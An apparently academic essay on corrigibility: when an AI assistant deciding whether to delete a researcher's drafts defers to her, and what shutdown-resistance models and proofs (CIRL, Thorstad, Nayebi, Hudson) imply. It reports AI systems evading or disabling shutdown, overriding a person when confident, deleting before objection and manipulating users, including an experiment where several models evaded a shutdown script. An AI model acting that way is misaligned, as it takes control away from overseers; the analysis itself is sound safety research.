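Suppose the agent knows that the researcher wants to delete drafts of published papers and keep all others. It also knows that 90 per cent of her old drafts are of published papers, but only she knows which ones. It is therefore 90 per cent confident that deleting each new folder is good, however many it has already dealt with. Ignoring curiosity, waiting scores 0.85 and acting scores 0.80, so the agent keeps asking.

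*Human Control* gives conditions that together guarantee a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it should. They include the agent knowing the person's values and knowing what she has observed. The assistant in this example doesn't know what she has observed.

This reason to ask lasts only while she knows more than the assistant. Suppose the assistant notices a pattern in the file names that makes it 99 per cent sure about 82 per cent of the folders and 50 per cent sure about the rest. It then asks about fewer than one folder in five. If it can search the journals' websites, it may not need to ask at all. A designer could block that access, but the assistant would then be less useful, and Garber and colleagues showed that giving an AI less information can make it defer less.

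Curiosity can also make an agent stop deferring early. An assistant that sees the results of its deletions stops deferring at 85 per cent confidence, so it would delete a draft to find out whether the paper had been published. With κ at 4, it defers until it is 93 per cent confident, so it would ask about the draft instead.

Asking the researcher may stay worthwhile for a long time when a fact is hard for an assistant to look up, such as a promise she made to a colleague over lunch. But an agent that can search faster and read more than she can will probably come to know more than she does about many other facts.

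### Preferences that change

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, lists three reasons a developer might want to change an AI's goal. The developer may have specified the goal wrongly, the AI may have generalised wrongly from its training, or the developer's own preferences may change, perhaps because AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. The third reason applies even if nothing has gone wrong.

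In active inference, this belongs in the part of the model that predicts how hidden states change over time. Suppose the researcher either wants her drafts deleted or wants them kept, and has a probability c of switching between the two at each step. If the assistant was certain at the start and has learned nothing since, its confidence after n steps is

$$p_n = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2c)^n$$

With c at 2 per cent, the assistant's confidence falls to 98 per cent after one step, 96.1 after two and 94.2 after three. A utility maximiser stops deferring above 95 per cent, so it has a reason to ask again after three steps. If she says "proceed", its confidence rises to 99.7 per cent and then falls again, so it asks her about one folder in three for as long as she keeps approving. A curious assistant that learns only from her answers stops deferring above 98.6 per cent, so it would ask about every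 folder.

The result depends heavily on the assumed value of c. The table shows what happens if the true rate is 2 per cent and the designer assumes a lower one.

| Assumed chance of change per step | Steps before it asks again | Its confidence when it last acts alone | True chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 27 | 95.1% | 67% |
| 0.02% | 264 | 95.0% | 50% |
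| 0 | Never asks again | 100% | Falls towards 50% |

With an assumed rate of 0.02 per cent, the assistant acts on a guess that has a 50 per cent chance of being right, while believing the chance is 95 per cent. Too high a rate wastes her time. At an assumed 10 per cent, the assistant would ask about every folder, even one step after it had been certain.

The assistant could learn the rate instead of taking it from the designer. If it starts with a uniform prior over c and sees no change for N steps, its average estimate is 1/(N + 2). If it treats that estimate as the true rate, it would wait 6 steps between questions after 100 steps without a change, and 53 after 1,000. Its deference still fades, but much more slowly than when it assumed fixed preferences. If the designer fixes the rate, the assistant keeps asking questions but can't correct the rate if it is wrong.

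An assistant that sees the result of each deletion has even less reason to ask. It learns from each result what its user wants now, so its confidence returns to 98 per cent before the next folder and never drops low enough for it to ask. If she changes her mind, it finds out by deleting something she wanted to keep.

### A preference for being obeyed

People may also value an AI's obedience for its own sake. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, in reply to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tampered with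 the button.

Thorstad doubts that this assumption holds once someone has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting, yet prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Likewise, for an agent that respects human preferences, evading a request is worse than honouring it, even if everything else turns out the same. This reason to defer doesn't depend on what the request reveals about the person's other wishes, so it can still apply when the agent is sure what the person wants.

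In an active inference model, the designer would add preferences about whether the agent consulted the person and whether it overrode her. The agent itself has to record both outcomes, so that it can't avoid the penalty by hiding what it has done.

Suppose acting without asking makes the outcome worse for her by v, measured as a fraction of what a good deletion is worth. An assistant that is certain what she wants then scores 1 − v for acting and 0.95 for waiting, so it waits if v is more than 0.05, which takes only a mild wish to be consulted.

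Getting it to obey her answer takes a much larger penalty. If she says "off" and the assistant is still certain that she is wrong, obeying scores 0 and overriding her scores 1 minus the penalty for disobedience. It obeys only if that penalty is more than 1, the whole value of the deletion. If both penalties were 0.5, the assistant would ask before deleting each folder but delete it even if she refused.

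Minding disobedience also doesn't restrain the assistant before she gives an order. If it doesn't mind acting without asking, it can delete the folder before she has a chance to object. Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, but the dog example begins after the owner has spoken.

Whether agents will care enough about such requests is partly an empirical question. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers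 at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown.

These results support the idea that a clear request often changes what a model does. They are weaker evidence about an agent that is confident the person is making a serious mistake, because stopping only meant leaving a few maths problems undone. Thorstad also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task.

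Critics could reply that an agent may misjudge how much people care about obedience, or may not care about it itself. Thorstad thinks they would have to defend that assumption, because an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair demand, but the agent's estimate of how much people mind disobedience is part of its model of them, and Carey's games show how much harm a single sign error can do. The agent may also be right that people mind very little. For example, if the researcher would rather not be asked about old drafts, an agent that respects her preferences will stop asking.

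### Ranking deference above the task

A designer who doesn't want to estimate how much people value obedience can make deference the agent's top priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, does this by splitting an agent's utility into five terms and weighting each one. The table gives example weights that meet the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.5.

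| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch will work | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all the agent's messages are true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing | 5 |
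| Task | The usefulness of the result | 1 |

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent that maximises this sum always waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. With the example weights, waiting scores at least 1 more than acting. The deference term depends only on what the agent does, so neither the agent's confidence about the task nor the person's reliability makes a difference. The proof also covers games with private information, where Garber and colleagues found that an agent maximising shared payoff may bypass a rational person.

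An active inference agent could use the weighted terms as its log preferences, but it would add epistemic value to them. In the two-state game, epistemic value is at most 0.69 nats, which is less than the margin of 1 in favour of waiting. But it could exceed the margin of 0.5 that the example weights leave between the smallest impact penalty and the largest possible gain on the task, so the agent could still cause a side effect to gain information. A larger model would need larger margins. An agent uncertain among 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, as in AssistanceZero's building game, could have up to 921 nats of uncertainty to resolve.

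Nayebi also bounds the chance that an imperfect agent fails in one round. It is at most a constant times the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utilities. The constant is 3.2 for the example weights, so if the planning error is 0.01 and there are no other errors, the chance of failure is below 3.2 per cent.

The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. It requires each of three margins to exceed a quantity that grows with the sum of the weights and with how much the agent values the future. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the weights always add up to more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, which excludes an assistant that cares about tomorrow's folders nearly as much as today's. Even when the requirement is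 met, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

Always waiting also has drawbacks. The certain assistant gives up 5 per cent of good deletions and has to ask about every one. In the one-round game it must even propose a deletion it is sure is harmful, because switching itself off also scores −1. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the corrigibility criteria and still leave people worse off on average. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the person stops the agent whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

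The agent also has to learn what counts as waiting, truth and impact. The 2025 version suggests measuring deference in a language model by the probability it gives to a stop token. The 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. If someone tampers with an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever misbehave, though a checker can examine a limited number of steps.

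Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a finite bonus for obedience may not be enough over many tasks. The bonus has to exceed everything the agent could gain by carrying on. If shutting down means giving up 100 good deletions, the bonus must be worth more than all 100, and more deletions would need a larger bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because infinity plus one task's value is no larger than infinity plus another's, so the agent can't choose between tasks.

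Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* order, in which the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only when they tie. Such utilities are called "non-Archimedean" because no amount of task value can outweigh one act of obedience. The value of shutting down must also depend on whether the person has asked for it. They warn that if the training data leave this out, a robot may learn to always prefer shutdown or never prefer it.

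The other two requirements in the title, uncertainty and incomplete preferences, do less for an agent that is already certain what people want, since it has no uncertainty left. Incomplete preferences let a person say that she can't compare two options, rather than make a forced choice that looks erratic. But Benavoli and colleagues prove that even with incomplete preferences, a robot with no uncertainty does better by not deferring to a person who makes mistakes.

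To follow the lexicographic order, an active inference agent needs to choose its policy in two passes. It first keeps only the policies least likely to disobey, then picks the one with the lowest G. Curiosity counts only in the second pass, so it can't outweigh obedience. Giving disobedience a preferred probability of zero and using a single pass can fail. The log preference for disobedience is then minus infinity, and so is the score of any policy that has any chance of disobedience. If every policy has some such chance, perhaps because a stop signal could arrive late, they all tie, which is the same problem as with the infinite bonus.

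The first pass can be so strict that the agent would give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of disobeying from two in a million to one in a million. Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive might kill someone. They expect shutdown to be easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. A designer could also tell the agent to ignore small risks, but if it ignored a one in a thousand risk of disobeying on each of 1,000 decisions, it would have a 63 per cent chance of disobeying at least once.

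### Obedience that does not rely on inferred values

Hard-coded shutdown needs no estimate of what people want, though in Carey's games it failed once the AI could avoid the button. *Human Control*, by Carey and Tom Everitt, works out what else is necessary. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to, including in situations where she would not normally give that order.
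- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility on average.

The last condition stops an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off. Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least neutral.

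Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shuts down when it should. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says. It still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what she wants. But if she simply wanted it to obey her, she would be worse off than if it had shut down. They prove that an aligned agent must rely on her instructions if it stays uncertain about what she wants and meets a few other conditions. An agent that knows her values can be aligned without listening to her.

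The agent's obedience and her vigilance also protect her if her values change. The agent will do no worse for her than if it had shut down, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

The researcher still counts as vigilant if she mistakenly refuses good deletions, but not if she mistakenly approves bad ones. Her mistaken refusals are the reason a utility maximiser would bypass her, so the guarantee can hold in exactly the cases where uncertainty-based deference ends. The drawbacks are that some good deletions never happen and that she has to spend time supervising the assistant.

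The harder problem is that vigilance and caution both depend on her true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or penalising large and irreversible effects. It isn't clear that these could ensure vigilance with certainty, as the definition requires. The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the overall result was good.

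### Whether a strong prior over policies would do

Active inference has a natural place for a rule about obedience. Besides G, an agent can have a prior over policies, written E, which makes some policies more likely whatever they are expected to achieve. It then chooses each policy with probability

$$Q(\pi) \propto E(\pi)\,e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}$$

Suppose the designer gives the assistant a prior that makes obeying an "off" a million times more likely than disobeying it. This preference doesn't weaken as the assistant becomes certain, but a large enough difference in G outweighs it. A million to one is 13.8 nats, so if γ is 1 and the assistant is sure that 14 more deletions would each be worth 1, it disobeys 55 per cent of the time. With γ at 10, two deletions are enough to make disobedience almost certain. A finite prior therefore keeps the assistant deferring only when it thinks little is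 at stake.

Setting the prior on disobedience to exactly zero is equivalent to hard-coding obedience, because nothing can outweigh it. This meets Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience if the assistant can always shut down when it chooses to, whereas a prior above zero never does. But it rules out only the policies that the designer has identified as disobedient. An assistant that is certain what the researcher wants can still delete the folder before the researcher can say "off", because acting scores 1 and waiting scores 0.95. If the designer also rules out acting before the researcher can respond, the assistant has to ask about everything.

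An agent can also learn E as a habit, by counting how often it has followed each policy. Suppose every policy starts with a count of one and the designer makes the assistant defer for its first 100 decisions. The prior then makes waiting 101 times as likely as acting. With γ at 10, an assistant that was sure what people want would still wait about 98 per cent of the time. But the habit adds only 4.6 nats in favour of waiting, so a moderately valuable task would outweigh it. The habit would also weaken each time the assistant acted alone.

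A designer can deal with agents that avoid a shutdown order, instead of disobeying it, by removing their reason to avoid it. One proposal, which Thorstad criticises, is to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. In simulated grids where they collect coins, these agents choose at random between short and long runs, even if a longer run would earn far more. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and argues that people should know how likely shutdown resistance is before accepting them.

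Hudson proposes a way to avoid most of that loss. The agent gets a free option to reject corrections. It scores each action as if it were going to use that option, and gets a small bonus, δ, for not using it. In active inference terms,

$$-G'(a,\text{accept}) = -G(a,\text{reject}) + \delta$$

Suppose deleting a folder adds 1 to the assistant's score, and disabling the researcher's stop button first lowers the score by 0.01. If the assistant deletes the folder and accepts a stop order, it scores 1 plus the bonus, δ. If it disables the button, it can score at most 0.99 + δ, so it leaves the button alone. Neither certainty about what people want nor curiosity affects this comparison, because accepting and rejecting a stop order get the same score before the bonus.

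Hudson proves that the method makes agents with a wide class of goals accept correction, with no loss of performance until a correction arrives, and tests it in two simulated grids. The method works only if interfering with the button leaves the agent worse off, so it would fail in a case like Carey's last game. It also gives the agent no new reason to ask, so an assistant that was sure what the researcher wanted would delete the folder straight away and stop only if the researcher noticed in time.
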